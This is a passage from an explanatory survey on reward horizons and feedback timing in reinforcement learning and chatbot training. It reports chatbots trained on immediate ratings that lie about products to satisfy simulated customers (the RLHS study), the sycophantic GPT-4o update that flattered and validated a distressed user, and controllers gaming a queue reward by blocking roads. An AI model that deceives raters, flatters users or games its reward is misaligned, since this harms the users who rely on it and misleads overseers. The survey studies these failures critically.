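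The one-step version's estimates matched their own targets about as closely as the 64-step version's did, but they were much farther from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the end of the row. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern. The estimate next to the goal would be slightly wrong, the estimate one step earlier would add its own error to that one, and so on back to the start. A bigger network and slower learning did little to prevent the error from growing.

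A simplified calculation shows what different ways of shortening the horizon do. Suppose that a reward lies 512 steps away and that every use of an estimate adds an error of ε in the same direction:

| Method | Error at the start | Weight on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| One-step learning, γ = 1 | 512ε | 1 |
| 64-step learning, γ = 1 | 8ε | 1 |
| One-step learning, γ = 0.99 | 99ε | 0.006 |
| One-step learning, γ = 1, episode ends after 64 steps | 64ε | 0 |

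Real errors vary and partly cancel, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Lowering γ to 0.99 cuts the accumulated error to about a fifth, because discounting shrinks errors as well as rewards. But it cuts the weight on the distant reward to less than a hundredth, so the error becomes about 33 times larger relative to the discounted reward. Learning from 64 steps at a time reduces the error far more and leaves the reward's weight unchanged.

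On the robot tasks, too, multi-step learning substantially improved results in many cases. Other tasks needed a shorter *policy horizon*, so Park and colleagues had one part of the system pick an intermediate goal and another pick actions to reach it. Without this split, no method they tested scored above zero on the eight-cube task. Their method, SHARSA, combines multi-step learning with the split. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks, and neither mastered all four with a billion transitions.

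### Distant goals say little about the next action

In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) identify a problem that would remain even if value estimates were accurate. It arises in systems that learn to reach whatever goal a user specifies.

These systems often learn by *hindsight relabelling*. The algorithm takes an action from a log, looks up a state that the agent reached later, and treats that state as the action's goal. A designer can choose how much later. Zhou and colleagues varied this distance in training, then tested every policy on the same tasks. During the test, a perfect planner supplied one nearby goal after another, so the policies never had to pursue a distant one.

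Training on distant goals still made the policies worse. Those that only imitated the log got much worse, while those that also learned from rewards declined less. However, some mixtures of near and distant goals preserved good performance.

The proposed explanation is that a distant goal contains little information about the next action. Suppose a log shows a robot placing three cubes, in every possible order equally often. A picture taken after the first placement shows which cube the robot moved first, which is about 1.6 bits of information. A picture of the finished arrangement provides none of that information, because all six orders end the same way. Mistakes that the agent later corrects have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues prove that, when the logged behaviour depends only on the current state, the information that a future state contains about the present action never increases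 as that state gets farther away. In their experiments, the networks responded by relying less on the goal, even when it was close.

Learning from rewards adds a second source of information, but when the discount factor γ is below 1, this information also fades as the reward gets farther away. If reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, wasting a step reduces the discounted return by 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away and by 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away. Zhou and colleagues therefore reject lowering γ as a remedy for long tasks with rare rewards.

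Instead, they trained one policy only on nearby goals and used it as a teacher for a policy with distant goals. The student learned to copy both the teacher's actions and how those actions respond to small changes in the situation. Adding this second kind of copying to an existing method raised success from 40% to 57% with two cubes and from 4% to 30% with three, but success with four cubes was only 3%.

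### Shortening the learning problem or shortening the objective

A longer horizon worked better in AppWorld and a shorter one worked better in the robot experiments, but the two sets of experiments changed the horizon in different ways. In AppWorld, a lower γ gave early turns less credit for the final outcome. In the combination lock, 64-step learning reduced the number of estimates between an action and its distant reward without reducing the reward's weight.

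ProCredit shortens the learning problem because its progress reward arrives at once, so an agent no longer has to wait for the end of an attempt to find out which turn helped. Ma and colleagues prove that, for tasks that some policy can always complete, adding this reward to the score leaves the best policies unchanged. This result no longer holds when the reward is combined with a per-turn discount, because part of the training signal then rewards attempts simply for being short.

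One way to classify a proposed change is to ask whether a learner with unlimited data and perfect estimates would still prefer the same behaviour as under the full objective. If it would, the change has only made learning easier; otherwise, it has altered the objective. Ending the episode early alters the objective in Nidadala and Guthi's chain of decisions, because the trap lies beyond the cut-off.

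Methods meant only to make learning easier can also fail the test. Park and colleagues note that multi-step learning assumes the logged behaviour was close to optimal within each short segment. If the log contains a wasteful detour, the 64 recorded rewards reflect it, and the algorithm may underrate a good opening action because of the bad ones that followed. Intermediate goals carry a similar risk, because the part of the system that chooses individual actions may not account for anything beyond the next goal. A later harm can influence those actions only if the part that picks the goals takes it into account.

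More frequent rewards don't reliably help either. On another set of text games, Wang and Ammanabrolu found that PPO succeeded 41% of the time when rewards came about every ten steps, 29% when they came about every three steps, and 58% when they came at almost every step.

### What task success leaves out

All these experiments measured how often agents completed their tasks, which is little evidence of what else they changed. AppWorld can catch damage inside its apps if somebody has written a check for it. But ProCredit's turn-by-turn progress reward uses only checks that fail before the agent starts. A check that the agent has left something alone passes at the start, so it can affect the final outcome but not the progress reward. The agent therefore gets no immediate penalty for breaking something it should have left alone, and no penalty at all if nobody wrote a check for it.

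The finding that training improves recovery more than single decisions is worrying for financial and database operations, where, as Zhu and colleagues point out, some actions are irreversible and each step has to be right. If an agent deletes the wrong records and then completes the rest of its work, the owner still loses the records. Even a reversible mistake may do harm before the agent corrects it, for instance if other people act on a wrong figure.

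It is unclear whether a longer horizon makes such harm more or less likely. In AppWorld, the undiscounted 9-billion-parameter agents took about seven more turns on hard tasks. They may have used some of those turns for checking, which would prevent damage, while others gave them more chances to change something by accident. A completion rate combines these two effects. Researchers could separate them by recording every change that a task did not require and comparing the totals at different values of γ.

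## What goes wrong when feedback comes before the consequences?

AppWorld's checks run after the agent has finished, so they can inspect whatever it changed. But people usually rate a chatbot's advice before anyone has acted on it. When a customer hasn't yet bought the television or a patient hasn't yet taken the tablets, the rater has to guess how the advice will turn out.

A longer horizon can't add these unmeasured effects to the reward. The reward instead depends on the rater's prediction of them, which the model can change through what it writes. Suppose the agent at the pumping station had to write a note about each discharge, and an inspector scored the note the same afternoon. Notes that made discharging sound harmless would score best, and the water would still reach the fifth station.

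Much chatbot training works roughly this way. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a user's utility from its "foresight value". The utility is the discounted sum of rewards from what happens after the conversation. The foresight value is what the rater, at the end of the conversation, expects that utility to be. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving better advice, but also by making the rater more optimistic.

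### Good ratings for bad purchases

Liang and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each, a customer chooses from three options and has a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Every option has a price and eight features. Only the chatbot can see the full list, which leaves some features unspecified.

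The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and chose the better of two conversations. Each setting had 10,000 of these comparisons for training. The measure of true utility is

- 0 if the customer buys nothing,
- −1 if the customer buys something that doesn't meet the requirement,
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

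In one example, televisions A and C have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. B costs $1,010, and its resolution is unspecified. Buying C scores 1, A scores 0.77, and B presumably scores −1. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback wrongly described B as an 8K set, and the customer bought it.

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell in all three settings. In the shop, Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average true utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has a true utility below 0, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement.

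Liang and colleagues then changed when the evaluator gives feedback. In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), the customer makes a choice, a model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator compares the conversations after seeing that outcome. True utility rose to 0.18. The paper describes satisfaction as still high, but average satisfaction fell from 0.97 to 0.41, or from about 4.9 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Some drop makes sense because much of the earlier satisfaction was based on false claims.

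The effect also spread beyond shopping. On a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before any of this training, 50% after training on immediate feedback in the shop, and 58% after training with hindsight.

In a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios, half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service just after deciding, then again after buyers had learned whether the item met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the regret rate was the share who returned it.

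| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the early ratings would have had no reason to prefer one chatbot over the other. The early ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had no detectable correlation with true utility.

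The study took about five minutes per person, and the outcome was a line of text about an imaginary purchase. A purchase is also an easy case for hindsight, because a buyer finds out about a missing feature almost at once, while a student who chose the wrong course might not find out for years.

### How an imperfect simulator can help

The simulator, a model whose prediction replaces the person's, can also be wrong, but the chatbot can't influence its errors. Developers can leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so the sales talk doesn't affect its prediction of what happens after the purchase.

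Suppose an evaluator gives 1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one, and the simulator reports the wrong outcome 20% of the time, at random. Recommending a suitable television earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and recommending an unsuitable one earns −0.6. Honest advice earns more on average as long as the simulator is right more than half the time. With immediate feedback, a false claim that the customer believes earns as much as a true one, and can earn more if it makes a cheap item look suitable.

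Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. True utility was 0.12 with the smaller simulator, 0.18 with the larger one, and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

Systematic errors are harder to fix than random ones, though. If a simulator always omits a certain harm, such as a laptop battery that swells in its third year, the model is trained as if that harm didn't exist, and more data won't help. Hindsight also only moves the cut-off further away, because the simulation still has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that ignoring everything after N steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1−γ) times the range of possible rewards per step. At γ = 0.99, this bound is about 36 times the range for N = 100 and 0.65 times for N = 500.

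Feedback given in hindsight can also miss the harm of hiding a better option. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which option A offered for $950 and option B for $770. The chatbot, which had been trained with hindsight, presented A as the only suitable model, and the customer bought it. The racks did adjust, so the simulated outcome was fine and the feedback didn't penalise the chatbot for leaving out B. A fuller version of the method reveals all the options to the evaluator. That is possible in a simulated shop, but people rarely learn how the choices they rejected would have turned out.

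Feedback based on outcomes also gives a model an incentive to manipulate those outcomes over several steps, which is one of the main arguments for short horizons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) describes a user who reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began to restore the previous version the next day.

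OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to its longer account, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Because the update combined several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past chats, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

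The checks before release relied on similar evidence. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The standard evaluations generally looked good too, but none of the evaluations that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that this had been the wrong call.

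Short-term feedback is only part of the explanation. The problem was obvious within two days of the release, and some testers had sensed it earlier, so nobody had to wait for distant consequences to notice it. A simple test for flattery might have caught it, and OpenAI has since committed to including one in its release process. Following users for longer would help more with harms that a tester can't see in a transcript.

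Ratings of Anthropic's model, Claude, show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among 1.5 million conversations, each kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

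Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which serves as the reward model in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes rated the more distorting answer higher. Most of this evidence concerns potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI.

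The problem persisted in 2026. In May, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a passage in which Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations seeking guidance on relationships and 38% of those on spirituality.

### Following users for weeks

Several randomised trials have now followed users long enough to compare early ratings with later effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults a short conversation with an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had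 fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen.

People's attachment didn't fade in the same way. Those with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship. Yet the warm versions didn't measurably improve their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

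Developers can't rely on asking for ratings a month later to fix the problem, because an AI's appeal doesn't always fade. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week study in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an AI or were in a group that had no AI conversations. Participants given a sycophantic AI consistently found it more helpful and understanding than those given a neutral one found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood as the weeks went by.

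People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others. The difference is small, but it would not have shown up in any rating of the AI. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

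Some effects may not come from bad answers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users for two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some reported asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

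Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Differences in how competent and autonomous people felt had also appeared, though neither was significant when the block ended. Only 442 people answered this last survey, so its results are less certain. Still, a user could correctly rate every ChatGPT answer as excellent while gradually losing the habit of asking other people for help.

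Long-term effects can also be good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) studied students' use of Flourish, an app built to support well-being. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, but it fell significantly faster among those who had it. AI use therefore doesn't always make people lonelier. The effect seems to depend on what the system is for and what it replaces.

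### Turning long-term outcomes into a training signal

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A few days earlier, Georgetown Law had noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes.

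Return visits track behaviour over months, but they may be the wrong thing to measure. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, although lonely people may also be more likely to keep using companions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI before the April update.

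Measuring satisfaction months later has a related weakness, because using an AI can change the preferences people judge it by. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Delaying the rating gives the consequences time to appear, but it also gives the system more time to influence the rater.

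Measures of well-being or skill avoid some of this. OpenAI had tried one before the update. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. OpenAI reported from this work that brief use of voice conversations was associated with better well-being, and prolonged daily use with worse outcomes.

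Such findings still have to reach the people who design the product. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the company's response for the New York Times. Safety researchers told them that the trial had led to the idea of suggesting breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea was reportedly set aside for months. ChatGPT began showing break reminders in August 2025.

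In March 2026, OpenAI announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes how the suite follows learners over time. A randomised trial to validate it was under way. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026), the suite tracks persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving, among other things. OpenAI also wants to use the results to improve its models, which would bring learning outcomes closer to the training signal.

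That last step is hard for statistical reasons. By the usual rule of thumb, a trial needs about 800 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations reliably, and about 3,100 to detect 0.1. Each trial takes several weeks and yields one comparison between two versions of a model, while the simulated shop supplied 10,000 comparisons for a single training run. The result also doesn't show which of a user's many conversations mattered, so the credit assignment problem returns on a scale of weeks. A company can therefore use long trials much more easily to decide whether to release a model than to train one.

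One compromise is to find early signs that predict the later outcome. OpenAI's Learning Lab, a research programme on AI in education, expects some of its questions to take years to answer. It plans to use shorter studies for earlier signals, according to Stanford SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*. Early signs are useful for research, but training a model to produce them can go badly wrong, even if they predict the outcome correctly.

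### When a step towards the goal becomes the goal

Alice may pick vegetables over ice cream because she prefers the taste, or she may dislike the taste and pick them for her health. An assistant that concludes only that Alice likes vegetables will keep serving them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to distinguish *terminal* goals, which people want for their own sake, from *instrumental* goals, which they want because of what they lead to. The paper shows that confusing the two even slightly can produce the worst possible behaviour.

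The example has three states. In the waiting state, the agent receives a reward of 0 per step, and each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of moving it to an intermediate state. There it receives a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or move on to the goal. At the goal, it receives a large reward M once and returns to the waiting state. The agent should maximise its average reward.

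If ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps waiting, one step in the intermediate state, and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stops in the intermediate state earns −1 per step forever, which is the worst any policy can do.

Now suppose the designer rewards the intermediate state with 5 instead of −1, as encouragement. A full round then earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there and never reaches the goal again. The same happens with any intermediate reward above 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the goal's reward.

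People give this kind of encouragement without meaning to. When a rater compares two short clips of behaviour, a clip that ends in the intermediate state looks better than one that ends in the waiting state, because the intermediate state is one move from the goal. The rater is judging the value of the final state, but standard reward learning methods assume that the choice reflects only the rewards inside the clips.

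Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant if each comparison shows two single moves from the same state and the comparisons together link all the states. With the numbers above, the intermediate state is worth about 97 more than the waiting state, and the goal about 99 more. Staying in the intermediate state therefore looks almost as good to an agent with this learned reward as being at the goal all the time, but the designer gets −1 per step. Longer clips make the learned reward a mixture of true reward and value, but in this example just over 2% value is enough to stop the agent from moving on.

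The rater in this example correctly predicts that the intermediate state leads to the goal, whereas the customers in the simulated shop made false predictions because the chatbot misled them. The error here comes from treating a prediction of reward as the reward itself, not from deception.

The problem is most severe when an agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay close to it for any length of time. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key but stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from ratings of therapists' transcripts. Raters would approve when a patient resists washing their hands for a minute, because treatment begins that way. A cured patient stops coming,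 so the system could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

The theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more complex settings, but they think their definition of the confusion is too strict to hold there. The therapist example is hypothetical, and they expect that a well-meaning company would notice the fault and patch it, though the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

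Rewarding progress doesn't have to cause this problem. ProCredit's progress reward was given only for new progress, so an agent got none of it for standing still. The same approach would work in the three-state example, where an agent that stayed in the intermediate state would make no further progress and would still lose 1 per step. But the designer has to know which part of the reward represents progress, and learning a reward from people's choices doesn't show which part that is.

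## How do effects on distant places and people drop out?

A traffic light can lengthen a queue three junctions away within minutes, well inside its controller's time horizon. The controller may still ignore that queue because the reward for clearing it goes to another controller. When many controllers share a network, someone has to decide whose rewards each one learns from.

Chu and colleagues made this decision with the spatial discount factor α. In their version, the controller at junction i maximises

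Σₖ γᵏ Σⱼ α^d(i,j) rⱼ(k)

where rⱼ(k) is the reward at junction j after k steps and d(i,j) is the number of links between the two junctions. A junction's reward is minus the total length of the queues on its approach roads.

Unless α = 1, each controller has a slightly different objective because it measures distance from its own junction. Suppose a controller can remove 10 cars from its own queue by adding 12 to a queue three links away. At α = 0.9, it counts the 12 cars as 8.7 and makes the trade, which leaves the network worse off. At α = 0.95, it counts them as 10.3 and does not make the trade.

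Chu and colleagues ran experiments on a five-by-five grid of junctions, a network of 28 junctions from Monaco, and two tasks in which a string of eight cars had to keep a steady distance. They tried values of α from 0.6 to 1 with six learning methods, and tracked progress by a total that gave every place equal weight. Three of the methods let controllers use only information from their own neighbourhood. These methods did best with α at 0.9 or 0.95 on the grid, at 0.9 in Monaco, and at 0.8 or 0.9 when the cars had to slow down together. They did best at α = 1 only in the other car task, which was the easiest of the four.

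So α served to help the controllers learn here, much like the guidance discount factor that Jiang and colleagues set below the evaluation factor. A controller that observes only its neighbourhood has trouble predicting distant rewards, and trying to predict them adds noise. The best values of α also discounted distant rewards fairly mildly. At α = 0.9, opposite corners of the grid, eight links apart, still count for 43% in each other's objectives.

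Better information made the discount less necessary. NeurComm, the team's own method, passes learned messages between neighbours, and its best setting was α = 1 in all four tasks. In Monaco it scored −226, while the three methods without messages scored between −359 and −529. But when the cars had to slow down, a method without messages did best, at α = 0.9.

The Monaco runs also had a side effect that no value of α could have prevented. The controllers that exchanged messages kept queues short, but delays at the junctions rose quickly. Chu and colleagues explain that the controllers blocked short roads where traffic enters the network to keep cars out, which added little to queue length. The reward counted queues but not delay, so even an objective that weighted all 28 junctions equally gave no weight to the time drivers lost.

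### Why discounting time also discounts space

Later theoretical work mostly dropped α and studied how much of a network a controller can safely ignore. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) starts from an objective that averages the rewards of all agents equally, but a complete table of values quickly becomes too large. If each of 28 junctions can be in ten combinations of state and action, the table has 10²⁸ entries, compared with 100,000 for a table covering one junction and four neighbours.

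Ignoring distant agents is safe if they barely affect the value in question. Qu, Wierman and Li prove that agents' effects on it fade with distance under three assumptions. First, an agent's next state depends only on its own action, its current state and the current states of its immediate neighbours. Second, each agent chooses its action based on its own state. Third, each agent's reward depends on its own state and action, and lies between 0 and a maximum r̄.

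Now take two situations that are identical within κ links of some agent and as different as one likes beyond that. After one step, the difference can have reached agents κ links away, since they have neighbours outside the identical zone. After two steps it can have reached agents κ − 1 links away. It arrives at the agent itself at step κ + 1 at the earliest, so the agent's expected rewards before then are the same in both situations. From then on they can differ by at most r̄ per step, and the discounted sum of those differences is at most

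γ^(κ+1)·r̄ + γ^(κ+2)·r̄ + … = γ^(κ+1)·r̄/(1−γ)

This is the *exponential decay property*. Even though nobody has chosen an α, an agent's weight falls with each link of distance, because its influence takes time to arrive and the discount factor γ shrinks later effects.

The same limit applies in the other direction, to how much an agent's action can change the value of a distant agent. The training method of Qu, Wierman and Li relies on this limit. Each agent adds up value estimates for the agents within κ links and leaves out everyone else's rewards.

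The guarantee can be very weak, however. The largest value any agent can have is r̄/(1−γ), so the bound on the ignored influence, as a share of that maximum, is simply γ^(κ+1):

| | κ = 5 links | κ = 20 links |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 53% | 11% |
| γ = 0.99 | 94% | 81% |

For the bound to fall below 5%, a controller has to take into account everything within 28 links at γ = 0.9, or within 298 links at γ = 0.99, the value Chu and colleagues used in training. Even if Monaco's 28 junctions were in a single line, the bound on how much one end could influence the other would be 76%, though the true influence may be far smaller.

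The reason an influence is small also matters. One example in the 2019 paper is an epidemic on a network, where each node is either infected or susceptible. An outbreak that takes 21 steps to reach a distant town can be just as bad there as it was next door. At γ = 0.9, the objective gives it only 11% of its full weight, entirely because of the discount. Heat leaking through a building, by contrast, actually weakens from room to room.

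In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) separate the effect of discounting from the weakening of influence across the network. For each agent, they add up the largest changes that the agent and each of its neighbours could make to the probabilities of the agent's next state. If that sum is at most some ρ below 1 for every agent, influence weakens as it spreads, even without discounting. Combined with discounting, the bound becomes (γρ)^(κ+1)·r̄/(1−γρ). With γ = 0.99, κ = 5 and ρ = 0.8, it falls from 94% of the maximum value with discounting alone to about 1.2%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from a property of the network that one could measure, so a designer who relies on it isn't quietly giving distant people less weight.

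### What breaks the guarantee

Without a discount, the simple argument fails, because r̄/(1−γ) has no finite value at γ = 1. Qu and colleagues show that no general argument can replace it for the average-reward objective, since their setting can encode problems such as colouring a graph so that neighbours never match. In a row of nodes with two colours, for example, the colour of the first node determines the colour of the last, however long the row. When interactions are weak enough for the ρ condition to hold, effects again decay with distance, and in numerical tests this decay also appeared in most randomly generated networks.

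Long-range links cause a different problem because the bound measures distance in links, not kilometres. A direct flight, for example, makes two distant cities neighbours in an epidemic. If every agent connects to every other, they are all one link apart and a controller has no distant agents to leave out. Qu, Wierman and Li acknowledge that their method then loses its advantage. According to *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Lin and colleagues later extended the approach to random and non-local links.

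Influence also spreads faster when agents can observe more of the network. If an agent reacts to something four links away and its reaction affects its neighbour, a disturbance travels five links in one step. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on how much distant differences can change an agent's value. When γ = 0.9 and everything within 20 links is identical, the bound is about 12% of the full range of values if agents observe only themselves, and 66% if they observe four links in every direction.

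Agents' behaviour can create links that the physical network lacks. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) splits the influence of one agent on another into two routes. Influence can pass directly through the environment, or it can pass through a policy, when an agent notices a change, acts differently and so affects a third party. For example, if a dispatcher opens a valve at one end of a river in response to a gauge at the other, the two ends interact within a single step, although water takes hours to flow between them.

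This second route depends on how sharply agents react to changes in their state, so its effect can be small when they react weakly. In one of the paper's examples, agent 2's next state copies agent 1's last action. Earlier tests use the worst case for agent 1's actions, so they treat the pair as fully coupled. But if a change in agent 1's state moves its action probabilities by at most 5 percentage points, it moves the probabilities of agent 2's next state by at most 5 points too. For a common type of policy, the bound on this reactivity is inversely proportional to the *temperature*, a setting that makes choices more random as it increases, so doubling the temperature halves the bound.

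It would be a mistake, then, to treat a network's locality as a fixed property of its pipes or roads.

 

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022) note in *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies may quickly become almost deterministic during training. More deterministic policies can carry influence farther, so a cut-off that was harmless early in training may leave out more of the distant effects later.

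Finally, there may be many distant agents. If each agent has four neighbours and paths never rejoin, there are 12 agents two links away and 78,732 agents ten links away. The number triples with each link, so the total effect stays bounded only if the effect on each agent shrinks to less than a third of its size with each link. Parts of the analysis by Wang and colleagues need a condition of this kind. If only discounting shrinks effects, γ has to be below 1/3, which gives an effective horizon of under 1.5 steps. On a river or a single road, where no agent has more than two neighbours, any γ below 1 is enough.

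A cut-off that looks safe for each distant person can still leave out a large total harm. Wang and colleagues' error estimate has a term for omitted distant rewards, separate from the error caused by ignoring distant conditions. Ignoring distant conditions makes a controller's predictions about its own neighbourhood slightly wrong, but if it ignores distant rewards, its objective gives it no reason to avoid harming distant people.

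### Choosing what to leave out

Distance is a crude guide to relevance, since many nearby variables don't matter either. Liang and colleagues have each agent learn which nearby variables affect what. Their method starts from the variables that directly affect the agent's reward and traces their causes back κ links. All other variables in the neighbourhood can be discarded. In their analysis, this at most doubles the bound on the error in the value estimate, or triples it if the policy also ignores the discarded variables.

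The agent has to detect the causal links in data. The number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the weakest link's strength, so a link half as strong needs about four times as much data. Such a method would therefore tend to discard by mistake a harm that occurs through weak or rarely active links, even when the harm is nearby.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs*, removed another practical limit, which is that tables of values work only for a finite list of states. Temperatures and electrical phases vary continuously, so the researchers replaced the tables with a compact set of features for each neighbourhood. They tested the method on heating buildings and synchronising coupled oscillators.

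All this concerns how well a controller can estimate values from nearby information. It is harder to determine how well the controller can act on that information. Zhang, Qu and colleagues compared policies that see only κ links away with the best policy that sees the whole network, using an objective that also rewards some randomness. The performance gap shrinks as κ grows, but they guarantee only a polynomial rate, which is much slower than exponential decay.

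Without a discount, local learning can also settle on a bad result when all agents share the same reward. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) gives an example with two agents who each choose *a* or *b*. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if they differ. If the other agent picks *a* with probability q, choosing *a* earns 2q on average and choosing *b* earns 1 − q, so *a* is better only if q is above 1/3. When both agents start below that, each learns to choose *b* more often, and they end up with 1 each instead of 2.

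This example shows that giving everybody's reward full weight is not enough to make a group serve everybody well, since neither agent is selfish, short-sighted or missing information. In a second example, agents that can't see the whole state stop learning even though one of them could do better by changing its own behaviour. Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove that a strong bonus for random choices can restore convergence to the best joint policy, but "best" then means best for the objective that includes the bonus.

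Qu and colleagues also caution that their analysis covers efficiency but not fairness. An average over a whole network can look excellent while the agents at one edge do badly.

### Excluding a causal route on purpose

In the work on networks, effects drop out because they are hard to learn or take a lot of computation. Designers may also want an effect to drop out. In *Agent Incentives*, for example, the designers of a content recommender want it to win clicks by suiting users' interests, not by changing their opinions.

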